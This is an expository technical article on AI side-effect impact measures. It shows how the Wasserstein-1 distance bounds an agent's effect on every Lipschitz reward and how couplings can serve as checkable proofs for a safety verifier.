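# Bounding an AI agent's impact over all Lipschitz rewards with the Wasserstein distance

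## Measuring an agent's impact across many possible rewards

An impact measure is a number that expresses how much an artificial agent changes the world. Researchers in AI safety study impact measures because an agent with a badly chosen goal does less damage if it changes little, and because "change little" may be easier to define than everything people care about. One definition considers a large set of reward functions, any of which might express what people want, and measures impact as the largest amount by which the agent shifts the expected value of any of them. If the set contains every function that varies gradually enough from state to state, this largest shift equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, by a theorem of optimal transport (the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible). The definition has no settled name, and its parts come from separate literatures on side effects,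 optimal transport and formal verification.

### A robot, a box and a vase

Most work on side effects uses the reinforcement learning framework, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a reward that arrives after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

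*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. To use invented numbers, suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when the box arrives. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase with probability 0.8, while a detour takes 6 steps and leaves the vase alone. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 and the detour 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, so the robot takes the direct route. A broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require and that the designer left out of the reward.

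A designer who foresees that the robot might break the vase can penalise it for doing so. But the robot might also short an electrical socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every such disruption. They also expect unlisted changes to be bad on average, since the present state of a room may already reflect its owners' preferences. A general penalty on change is appealing because it would discourage these changes without requiring the designer to list them.

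### Change compared with what?

The starting state is a poor point of comparison, because a robot penalised for every departure from it would resist all change, including natural changes and those made by people. Amodei and colleagues suggest instead comparing the predicted distribution over future states under the agent's policy with the one under a policy that does almost nothing. Each distribution gives the probabilities of the states the world may be in, either at a fixed time or averaged over time. The behaviour that produces the second distribution is the baseline. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a paper presenting a suite of small test worlds, most approaches at the time used inaction as the baseline.

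Doing nothing can cause harm. A robot that stops moving halfway through lifting a heavy box may drop it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. The designer then needs a different baseline policy that is known to be safe, which can be hard to find. The choice of baseline also creates incentives for the agent, such as a reason to undo finished work.

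Comparing distributions rather than single histories prevents luck from affecting the measure. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed history, but nobody could have predicted in which direction, so the probability of an Alice victory is about the same with the AI as without it. Armstrong and Levinstein look for changes that are predictable in advance, so they would count this as low impact.

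### Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty

Their baseline is a world in which the AI never comes on. A signal through a wire switches it on, and the wire runs through a noisy medium that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X for the event that it does not. Because ¬X has some probability, however small, the distribution of worlds given ¬X makes sense. The AI then maximises

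$$U = u - \mu \cdot \mathrm{Pen},$$

where u is a bounded utility function for the task, Pen is the impact penalty and μ sets its weight. (A utility function, like a reward function, attaches numbers to outcomes.)

Armstrong and Levinstein try several penalties. The one that matters most here takes a large set 𝒰 of utility functions and a large set K of facts compatible with both X and ¬X:

$$\mathrm{Pen} = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\; S \subset K} \left| \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S \cup X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S \cup \neg X) \right|.$$

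The formula compares expected utility with the AI on and with it off, for each utility function u′ and each collection S of facts, and takes the largest gap. If the AI has little impact, learning that it is on should barely change anyone's expectations, whatever they value and whatever else they know. When S is empty, the formula reduces to the largest change in expected utility over 𝒰.

The difficulty is then choosing 𝒰. Armstrong and Levinstein propose, in a footnote, that the AI or another superintelligence select a class likely to contain the utility functions humans have or might have, plus a variety of others as a precaution. They exclude functions that care directly about whether the AI is on, since these would show a large change whatever the AI did. Selecting such a class would be very demanding, and a class with a simple mathematical description would avoid that step.

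They also consider comparing the two distributions without any utility functions. The usual tool, Kullback–Leibler divergence, doesn't work here because it is infinite whenever one distribution gives zero probability to something to which the other gives positive probability, and worlds with the AI on have zero probability given ¬X. The same problem arises in the vase example. An idle robot never gets the box across the room, so the divergence from inaction is infinite for both the careful route and the careless one, and can't be used to tell them apart.

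### Penalties over a chosen or sampled set

Later methods replaced the maximum with an average or a sum, and the reward the agent receives with the reward it could still obtain.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count lost options. Let ρ(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x: the expected value of a reward of 1 for getting to y, discounted by the number of steps, under the best policy for getting there. If s is the current state and s′ the baseline state, the penalty is

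$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\rho(s'; y) - \rho(s; y),\, 0\big),$$

the average loss of reachability over all states. In the box example, let there be four states: the box on either side of the room, the vase whole or broken. Leave out discounting, so that only the possibility of getting somewhere counts. From the baseline state the robot can reach all four. Once the vase is in pieces it can reach only two, and the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The detour costs nothing, because the robot can carry the box back.

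Attainable utility preservation extends the idea from reaching states to arbitrary goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a finite set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the best expected discounted reward still obtainable after action a in state s. The penalty compares each action with a no-op, written ∅:

$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

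The method divides this penalty by a scaling term, multiplies it by λ, and subtracts the result from the agent's task reward. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, with values drawn at random between 0 and 1. Five were enough to prevent the side effect in one of the small grid worlds. The correct reward did not have to be among the auxiliary rewards, which suggests that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. Turner's earlier online post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, had defined the penalty over all computable utility functions, which no computer can go through, so the random sample is a practical substitute.

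The future-task method gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues draw the later task uniformly from all goal states, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The agent gets full credit for a task if it does at least as well as a reference agent that starts from the baseline state, so it gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. In deterministic worlds, the method produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

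These methods work in small test worlds, but they do not bound the harm to a reward outside the set. Lindner and colleagues note that attainable utility and future tasks still require someone to specify which tasks matter. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) add that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose λ and no formal guarantee on how often the agent does something undesirable. Averaging weakens the guarantee even inside the set. If the average change over k rewards is ε, a single reward may have changed by as much as kε. With 30 rewards, an average change of 0.01 allows a change of 0.3 in the one that people care about.

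*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an average in its framework for agents that provably accept correction and shutdown. It averages |E[uᵢ] before − E[uᵢ] after| over k auxiliary utilities with values in [0, 1], where the expectations come from the agent's beliefs about the state before and after it acts. Unlike the penalty of Turner and colleagues, this one uses the expected value of the state itself and does not maximise over later policies. Replacing the average with a maximum, and the finite list of utilities with an infinite class, gives the definition of impact that comes next.

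### Impact over a reward class

Let P be the state distribution with the agent and Q the state distribution under the baseline. Let F be a reward class, meaning the set of reward functions over which a guarantee is to hold. The impact over F is

$$I_F(P, Q) = \sup_{R \in F} \left| \mathbb{E}_P[R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \right|.$$

The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no member of the class exceeds; for a finite class it is the maximum. Probability theorists call a quantity of this form an integral probability metric. It is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and is zero when P = Q. It can be zero for different distributions too, if every reward in F has the same expected value under both. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty with no extra facts is this quantity, with 𝒰 as the class.

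The definition is useful because it can bound an agent's harm without anyone knowing which reward in F is the true one. If I_F(P, Q) ≤ ε and the true reward belongs to F, then the agent lowers the expected true reward by at most ε. It also raises the expected true reward by at most ε, because the absolute value counts gains and losses alike.

The vase example shows how much the measured impact depends on F and on the baseline. Suppose one reward is 1 if the box is across the room, and another is 1 if the vase is whole. Their expected values once the robot has had time to finish are as follows.

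| Behaviour | Box across the room | Vase whole |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 1 |
| Direct route | 1 | 0.2 |
| Detour | 1 | 1 |

If F contains only the vase reward and the baseline is inaction, the direct route has impact 0.8 and the detour has none. If F also contains the box reward, both routes have impact 1, because moving the box counts as a change. If the baseline is the detour instead, the direct route again has impact 0.8 over both rewards. A broader F protects more interests, but when the baseline is inaction, it also counts the task itself as impact.

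F cannot be so broad as to contain every reward function. Suppose P and Q differ. Then some event A has different probabilities under the two, and a reward that pays c when A occurs and 0 otherwise changes in expectation by

$$c \cdot |P(A) - Q(A)|,$$

which grows without limit as c does. For the vase, with inaction as baseline, the change is 0.8c. More generally, if F contains every multiple of each of its members, the impact over F is either zero or infinite. Such a class can detect a change but cannot measure it. Turner and colleagues met a related problem, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy as it was but alters the penalty, and this is why they divide by a scaling term.

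One remedy is to limit the size of rewards. If F is the set of all functions with values between 0 and 1, the impact equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any one event. This distance is always finite, but it doesn't reflect how large a change is. If the robot is certain to nudge the box by a centimetre, the probability that the box has moved goes from 0 to 1, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, just as it would be if the robot were certain to wreck the room.

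The other remedy is to limit the slope by admitting only 1-Lipschitz rewards, which satisfy |R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of states. Here d(x, y) is a chosen distance between states, called the ground metric. A one-centimetre nudge then changes any reward by at most the distance d assigns to it, and multiplying a reward by a large c generally takes it out of the class. The impact over this class is the Wasserstein-1 distance between P and Q, by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality.

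### What a verifier would have to prove

A definition of impact can support a safety guarantee only if someone can show that a given agent's impact stays under a set limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme for such guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the agent's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the agent meets the specification according to the model, or a sound bound on the probability that it fails to. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, includes verifiable world models because they could allow precise reasoning about an AI's potential impacts.

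A limit on impact can serve as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. Allowing a small impact relaxes that requirement. They also require that an agent be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. An agent can completely satisfy "impact at most ε", provided the class of rewards F is limited. If F were unlimited, only an agent that left the state distribution unchanged could satisfy it.

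For a policy with state distribution P_t at time t, and a baseline with state distribution Q_t, the verifier would have to prove that

$$\left| \mathbb{E}_{P_t}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{Q_t}[R] \right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } R \in F \text{ and every } t \le T,$$

where T is the last time the guarantee covers. Both distributions come from the world model, so an error in the model carries over to the guarantee. With a finite F the verifier could go through the rewards one at a time. The class of 1-Lipschitz rewards is infinite, and testing a sample of them can show that the impact is too large but never that it is small enough. A proof has to cover all of them at once, which is the practical reason for turning the supremum into a single distance.

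The verifier can check a proof without having to find it. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) built a system in which an agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to each operation it requests, and a small trusted program runs the operation only if the proof is correct. The agent, which nobody has to trust, finds the proof. This may take a long search, but language models are now making the search easier. An impact limit could work the same way if there were a compact, easily checked proof of an upper bound on the supremum.

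## Why the worst Lipschitz reward equals the cost of moving probability

The ground metric d has to behave like an ordinary distance. It is zero only between a state and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct way: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A reward R is L-Lipschitz if

$$|R(x) - R(y)| \le L \, d(x, y) \quad \text{for all states } x, y.$$

The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of R. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) define it in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* as the largest ratio of a change in the function's value to the distance over which the change occurs. It is the steepest slope of the reward, so if d is in metres, L is in reward per metre.

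Suppose a robot works in a corridor where a box can stand at one of three marks, A, B and C. B is 1 metre from A, and C is 2 metres beyond B, so d(A, C) = 3. The reward with values (0, 1, 3) at A, B and C is 1-Lipschitz because it rises by 1 per metre. The reward (0, 2, 3) is not, because it rises by 2 over the metre from A to B. If the robot stays idle, people passing through leave the box at A with probability 0.8 and at B with probability 0.2, so the baseline distribution over (A, B, C) is Q = (0.8, 0.2, 0). If the robot runs, the distribution is P = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

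### Couplings

A coupling π of Q and P is a joint distribution over pairs of states (x, y) in which x has distribution Q and y has distribution P. It can be read as a plan for turning the baseline into the distribution with the agent, where π(x, y) is the amount of probability that moves from x to y. This is one coupling for the corridor:

| | To A | To B | To C | Total (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
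| From A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| From B | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| From C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (with agent) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

Most of the probability stays where it is, and 0.3 moves from A to C. The cost of a coupling is the expected distance moved, which here is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the lowest cost that any coupling can achieve:

$$W_1(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \pi}\,[d(x, y)].$$

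Gaspard Monge posed an earlier version of this problem in 1781, about moving earth, in which everything at one place had to go to a single destination. The corridor has no such plan, because the 0.8 at A has to split. Leonid Kantorovich's formulation, with couplings, allows splitting. It also guarantees that at least one plan exists, since x and y can always be drawn independently. In the corridor the independent coupling moves 0.16 from A to B, 0.24 from A to C, 0.1 from B to A and 0.06 from B to C, for a cost of

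$$0.16 \times 1 + 0.24 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.06 \times 2 = 1.1.$$

This is wasteful, since some probability leaves B while other probability arrives there.

Moving C to 30 metres from A would raise the Wasserstein-1 distance from 0.9 to 9, while the total variation distance would stay at 0.3. Peyré (2025) proves in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that the two distances are equal when any two different states are at distance 1.

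### The duality theorem and its conditions

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the equality

$$\sup_{R \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \left| \mathbb{E}_P[R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \right| = W_1(P, Q).$$

The left side is the impact over the class of 1-Lipschitz rewards, and the right side does not involve rewards. The absolute value makes no difference, because if R is 1-Lipschitz then so is −R, which rises by as much as R falls.

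*On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) traces the theorem to a 1942 paper in which Kantorovich proved it for compact metric spaces. The modern statement usually assumes that the state space is complete and separable and that both distributions have finite first moments. A space is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually all lie arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. It is separable if some countable set of states comes arbitrarily close to every state. Finite sets and Euclidean space have both properties.

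A distribution has a finite first moment if the expected distance from some fixed state is finite. This always holds when distances are bounded, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose that for n = 1, 2, 3, … the box ends up 2ⁿ metres from A with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Each n adds 1 to the expected distance from A, so a reward equal to that distance has an infinite expectation. Ok and Weaver (2021), in *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions*, show that the first moment is finite if and only if every Lipschitz function has a finite expectation. They also note that the equality holds on any separable metric space, complete or not. Completeness ensures that some coupling attains the infimum of the cost.

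### No reward can change by more than the cost

Half of the theorem takes three lines to prove. Let π be any coupling and R any 1-Lipschitz reward. Since x has distribution Q and y has distribution P,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_P[R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[R] &= \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(y) - R(x)] \\
&\le \mathbb{E}_\pi[d(x, y)].
\end{aligned}$$

The same argument applied to −R bounds the fall in expected reward. So the expected value of any 1-Lipschitz reward changes by at most the cost of π. The proof works for any plan π, even a poor one, and does not require knowing R.

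The coupling with the smallest expected distance gives the tightest of these bounds, so the impact is at most W₁(P, Q). It remains to show that some reward changes by that full amount.

### Some reward reaches the cost

With finitely many states x₁, …, x_n, finding the cheapest coupling is a linear program, meaning a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Write d_ij for the distance from x_i to x_j, q_i and p_j for the probabilities under Q and P, and π_ij for the probability moved. The program is

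$$\min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,\pi_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \pi_{ij} = q_i, \quad \sum_i \pi_{ij} = p_j.$$

Every linear program has a partner, its dual. To find it, attach a number f_i to each constraint on what leaves x_i and a number g_j to each constraint on what arrives at x_j, and add the constraints to the objective with these weights. After regrouping, the objective becomes

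$$\sum_i f_i q_i + \sum_j g_j p_j + \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\,(d_{ij} - f_i - g_j).$$

For a genuine coupling the added terms are zero, so this still equals the cost. Now drop the constraints and minimise over every π ≥ 0. With more choices available, the minimum can only fall. If f_i + g_j exceeds d_ij for some pair, a large π_ij drives the expression to minus infinity. Otherwise the best choice is π = 0, which leaves the first two sums. The highest lower bound obtainable in this way is the value of the dual program:

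$$\max_{f, g} \; \sum_i f_i q_i + \sum_j g_j p_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i + g_j \le d_{ij} \text{ for all } i, j.$$

The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains the dual with a story about freight. An operator has to ship goods from warehouses to factories and knows what a carrier would charge per unit on each route. A vendor offers to do the whole job for a price f_i per unit collected at warehouse i and g_j per unit delivered to factory j. If f_i + g_j never exceeds the carrier's charge for the route from i to j, the operator cannot pay less by arranging the shipping alone. The vendor wants the highest prices that meet this condition.

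The two programs have the same optimal value if the original one has an optimal solution, by the strong duality theorem of linear programming. The original program has one because the independent coupling satisfies its constraints and no entry of a coupling can exceed 1. The highest total price the vendor can charge therefore equals the cost of the cheapest plan.

The dual still has two sets of numbers where the impact has a single reward. Because d is a metric, one function can replace both. Take an optimal f and g and define

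$$R(x) = \min_i \, [\, d(x_i, x) - f_i \,].$$

This function has three useful properties.

- It is 1-Lipschitz. By the triangle inequality, moving from y to x raises each term in the minimum by at most d(x, y), so it raises the minimum by at most d(x, y).
- R(x_j) ≥ g_j for every j, since the constraints give g_j ≤ d_ij − f_i for every i.
- −R(x_j) ≥ f_j for every j, since one of the terms in the minimum for x_j is d_jj − f_j = −f_j.

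Putting these together,

$$W_1(P, Q) = \sum_i f_i q_i + \sum_j g_j p_j \le \mathbb{E}_P[R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \le W_1(P, Q),$$

where the last step is the inequality already proved for every 1-Lipschitz reward. All the terms must then be equal, so R changes by exactly the Wasserstein-1 distance. This completes the proof for finite state spaces.

The result extends to infinite spaces by approximation. Cut the space into small cells and move the probability in each cell to one state inside it. Finitely many cells contain almost all the probability, and the rest can go to one fixed state. Separability provides the cells, and the finite first moment makes the remainder cheap to move. Ok and Weaver use a construction of this kind. It yields distributions P′ and Q′ on finitely many states with W₁(P, P′) ≤ ε and W₁(Q, Q′) ≤ ε. Write I for the impact over 1-Lipschitz rewards. Then

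$$W_1(P, Q) \le W_1(P', Q') + 2\varepsilon = I(P', Q') + 2\varepsilon \le I(P, Q) + 4\varepsilon.$$

The first step is the triangle inequality for W₁, which holds because one transport plan can be carried out after another. The equality follows from the finite case, because any 1-Lipschitz reward on finitely many states extends to the whole space by R(x) = min_i [R(x_i) + d(x_i, x)]. The last step uses the easy half of the theorem: replacing P by P′ or Q by Q′ changes the expectation of a 1-Lipschitz reward by at most ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, W₁(P, Q) ≤ I(P, Q). Peyré proves the duality for compact spaces without this approximation, using a hyperplane to separate a point from a convex cone.

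### The worst reward rises at full slope wherever probability moves

For a coupling π and a 1-Lipschitz reward R, the gap between the cost and the change in expected reward is

$$\sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, d_{ij} - \big(\mathbb{E}_P[R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[R]\big) = \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\,\big[\, d_{ij} - (R(x_j) - R(x_i)) \,\big].$$

No term on the right is negative, so the gap is zero only if R(x_j) − R(x_i) = d_ij on every route that carries probability. This condition, called complementary slackness in linear programming, means that the reward increases as steeply along those routes as the Lipschitz condition allows. When the gap is zero, π is an optimal coupling and R is a worst-case reward.

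In the corridor, the reward (0, 1, 3) has this property. It rises by 3 from A to C, and the coupling in the table moves probability only from A to C. Its expected value is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 under the baseline and 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.1 with the agent. The change of 0.9 equals the coupling's cost, so W₁(P, Q) = 0.9.

We can check this number with a separate formula. For states on a line, W₁ is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, as *Computational Optimal Transport* shows. The probability that the box is at A is 0.8 without the agent and 0.5 with it, so the functions differ by 0.3 over the metre from A to B. The probability that it is at A or B is 1 without the agent and 0.7 with it, so they also differ by 0.3 over the next 2 metres. The area is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9, which matches.

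More than one coupling can have the minimum cost. We could also describe the robot's effect as moving 0.2 from B to C, 0.2 from A to B to replace it, and 0.1 directly from A to C. The cost is again 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the reward (0, 1, 3) rises at the maximum allowed slope on all three routes.

The worst reward can also vary, but only at states off the routes. With R(A) = 0 and R(C) = 3, B must have reward 1 because it lies on the way from A to C. Suppose there were a fourth state D, which the box never reaches, at distance 2 from A, 1 from B and 2 from C. Its reward could be anything between 1 and 2 without affecting the result.

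The same picture holds in Euclidean space. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) defines a transport ray as a line segment, extended as far as possible, along which a 1-Lipschitz function changes at the full rate of 1 per unit of distance. Different rays can meet only at their ends. A plan is optimal if it moves probability only along these rays and either always in the direction the function increases or always in the direction it decreases. Korotin and colleagues use this fact to construct test problems. They pick a 1-Lipschitz function and move a known distribution along its rays to get a second distribution whose Wasserstein distance from the first they can calculate.

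### Steeper rewards

If R is L-Lipschitz, then R/L is 1-Lipschitz. Multiplying by L turns every 1-Lipschitz reward into an L-Lipschitz one, so the whole theorem scales:

$$\sup_{R \text{ } L\text{-Lipschitz}} \left| \mathbb{E}_P[R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \right| = L \cdot W_1(P, Q).$$

In the corridor with L = 2, the worst reward is (0, 2, 6), and its expected value changes by 1.8. To guarantee that no L-Lipschitz reward changes by more than ε in expectation, a verifier must therefore prove that W₁(P, Q) ≤ ε/L. Asadi and colleagues use this scaling to bound how much errors in a learned world model can distort predictions of total reward. They divide the reward by its Lipschitz constant, apply the duality, and multiply the result by the constant.

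### Couplings give upper bounds and rewards give lower bounds

W₁ is both a minimum over couplings and a maximum over rewards, so a suboptimal coupling gives a value that is too high, and a reward other than the worst one gives a value that is too low. A partial solution to the corridor problem might give the following results.

| What they have found | Value | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coupling | Cost 1.1 | Impact is at most 1.1 |
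| Move 0.3 from A to C | Cost 0.9 | Impact is at most 0.9 |
| Reward (0, 0, 2) | Change 0.6 | Impact is at least 0.6 |
| Reward (0, 1, 3) | Change 0.9 | Impact is at least 0.9 |

A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the impact, and every coupling gives one, so a bad coupling can make a safe agent fail the check but cannot make an unsafe one pass. If the limit is 1.2, the independent coupling is enough to show that the robot complies, even though it overstates the impact by more than a fifth. If the limit is 1, the independent coupling can't show whether the robot complies, and someone has to look for a better one.

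A coupling is also easy to check. The verifier confirms that no entry is negative, that the rows add up to Q and the columns to P, and that the cost is within the limit. The list of entries can be short, because some optimal coupling lies at a corner of the feasible set and so has at most 2n − 1 nonzero entries. This is one less than the 2n constraints on the totals, because both sets of totals add up to 1, which makes one constraint redundant. For a model with a million states, the list has fewer than two million entries, out of a trillion pairs of states. It can therefore serve as the compact proof of an upper bound that a scheme like that of Ciliberto and colleagues requires.

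The check requires the exact totals. Pairing a thousand simulated runs that include the agent with a thousand that don't gives a coupling of only the two samples, so the sampling error has to be bounded separately. When the model has too many states to list, the coupling has to come from the model's structure, for instance by following the world with and without the agent through the same random events.

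A witness reward is a 1-Lipschitz reward whose expected value changes by more than the limit. Finding one proves that the agent exceeds the limit, just as finding a coupling with a cost within the limit proves that the agent stays within it. The witness also identifies an interest that the agent might damage. Failing to find a witness doesn't prove that the agent stays within the limit, because the search may have missed one.

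### Why a trained critic cannot certify safety

A popular machine learning method for searching for the worst reward is the Wasserstein GAN, in which one neural network generates data, such as images, and another, the critic, assigns a number to each sample. Training adjusts the critic so that its average on real data exceeds its average on generated data by as much as possible, while keeping its slope near or below 1. If the critic were the best possible 1-Lipschitz function, the difference between these averages would equal W₁. It seems natural to measure an AI agent's impact the same way, by training a critic on states with and without the agent and taking the difference between its averages.

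*Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) says that the critic's optimised value implies an upper bound on how much the expectation of any Lipschitz function can differ between the two distributions. That is correct at the exact optimum, where the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound coincide. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that the Wasserstein GAN objective does not guarantee that training will reach the optimum. A coupling whose transport cost equals the critic's value would confirm that the critic is optimal, but that coupling would establish the upper bound without the critic.

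Estimates from trained critics can be far from the true distance. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, took two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs each. Because the sets were finite, they could calculate the true distance, 41.21, by linear programming. They then trained critics on the same sets for 300,000 steps, using a range of settings. Since a critic with slope K measures K times the distance, they divided each result by the steepest slope they had observed. The estimates were about ten times too low. The true maximum slope may be steeper than any they observed, and dividing by it would make the estimates even lower. Even in a two-dimensional problem, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the estimate.

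This may not matter for a generative model, and Stanczuk and colleagues argue that such models work well partly because they fail to approximate the distance. But it would be dangerous for a safety check. If the limit on impact were 10 and the true impact were 41, a critic whose estimate was too low by a factor of ten would give about 4, and the agent would pass.

Critics can also overestimate the distance. Korotin and colleagues tested ten neural methods on their problems with known answers, in 2 to 128 dimensions and on images. In the high-dimensional tests, every method overestimated the distance in some cases and underestimated it in others, usually by a notable amount. One cause of overestimates is that several popular methods only penalise steep slopes, so the trained critic may not be 1-Lipschitz, in which case its value is not a valid lower bound. Some network designs fix this by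 guaranteeing a slope of at most 1, but the search for the best critic is still just as incomplete.

There is a simple way to turn an unreliable critic h into a valid witness reward. Choose some states a₁, …, a_m and define

$$R(x) = \min_k \, [\, h(a_k) + d(x, a_k) \,].$$

This function is 1-Lipschitz for any h, by the same argument as in the theorem's proof. Korotin and colleagues call functions of this shape MinFunnels and prove that they can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a compact set in Euclidean space as closely as desired. If the expected value of R changes by more than the limit, the agent has too much impact, even if the critic was poorly trained. A smaller change doesn't prove that the impact is within the limit, so the verifier still needs a coupling.

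## Which rewards the bound covers

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality limits the change in the expected value of any L-Lipschitz reward to L · W₁(P, Q). On a finite state space, every reward is L-Lipschitz for some L, because there are only finitely many pairs of states and L can be the largest ratio of reward difference to distance among them. On a continuous space, states can be arbitrarily close together, so this ratio can grow without limit, and many ordinary rewards have no finite L.

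Suppose the rules forbid leaving a box in a marked zone in front of a fire door. Without the robot, the box stands e metres outside the zone. The robot pushes it e metres, onto the line, which counts as inside. The Wasserstein-1 distance (W₁) between the two outcomes is e, but the probability of a violation rises from 0 to 1. A reward that is −1 when the box blocks the door and 0 otherwise falls by 1 however small e is, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) uses the same pair of point masses to show that W₁ can shrink to zero while the probability of some event still differs by 1.

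Threshold rewards are common in reinforcement learning. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) points out that in navigation and robotics the reward often comes from reaching a set of goal states, so it jumps at the edge of that set. The reward for getting the box across the room is an example.

### Replacing a threshold with a ramp

W₁ can still limit the probability of an event A if the baseline rarely comes close to A. Let d(x, A) be the distance from state x to the nearest part of A, choose a width r > 0, and define

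$$h(x) = \max\big(0,\; 1 - d(x, A)/r\big).$$

This function is 1 on A, slopes down to 0 at distance r, and stays at 0 beyond. By the triangle inequality, d(x, A) changes by at most d(x, y) between x and y, so h is (1/r)-Lipschitz. Write Aʳ for the set of states within r of A. Then

$$P(A) \le \mathbb{E}_P[h] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[h] + \frac{W_1(P,Q)}{r} \le Q(A^r) + \frac{W_1(P,Q)}{r}.$$

The first step holds because h is 1 on A and never negative, the second follows from duality, and the third holds because h is at most 1 and is 0 outside Aʳ. So the probability of A with the agent is at most the baseline probability of coming within r of A, plus W₁/r.

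Suppose the box is equally likely to be at any distance between 0 and 10 metres from the zone under the baseline, and the robot's W₁ is 0.005 metres.

| Width r | Baseline probability within r | W₁/r | Bound on P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.2 m | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 1 m | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

A narrow ramp makes the last term large because it is steep, while a wide one counts many harmless positions as near misses. Setting r = 0.2 metres gives an upper bound of 4.5% on the probability that the robot blocks the door. In the earlier example, where the box always starts e metres from the zone, no width gives a bound below 1, which is correct because the robot always blocks the door.

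*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) gives the exact worst case. For a closed event A, the highest probability that any distribution within W₁ distance δ of Q can give to A is

$$\inf_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda \delta + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\max(0,\, 1 - \lambda\, d(X, A))\big] \Big\}.$$

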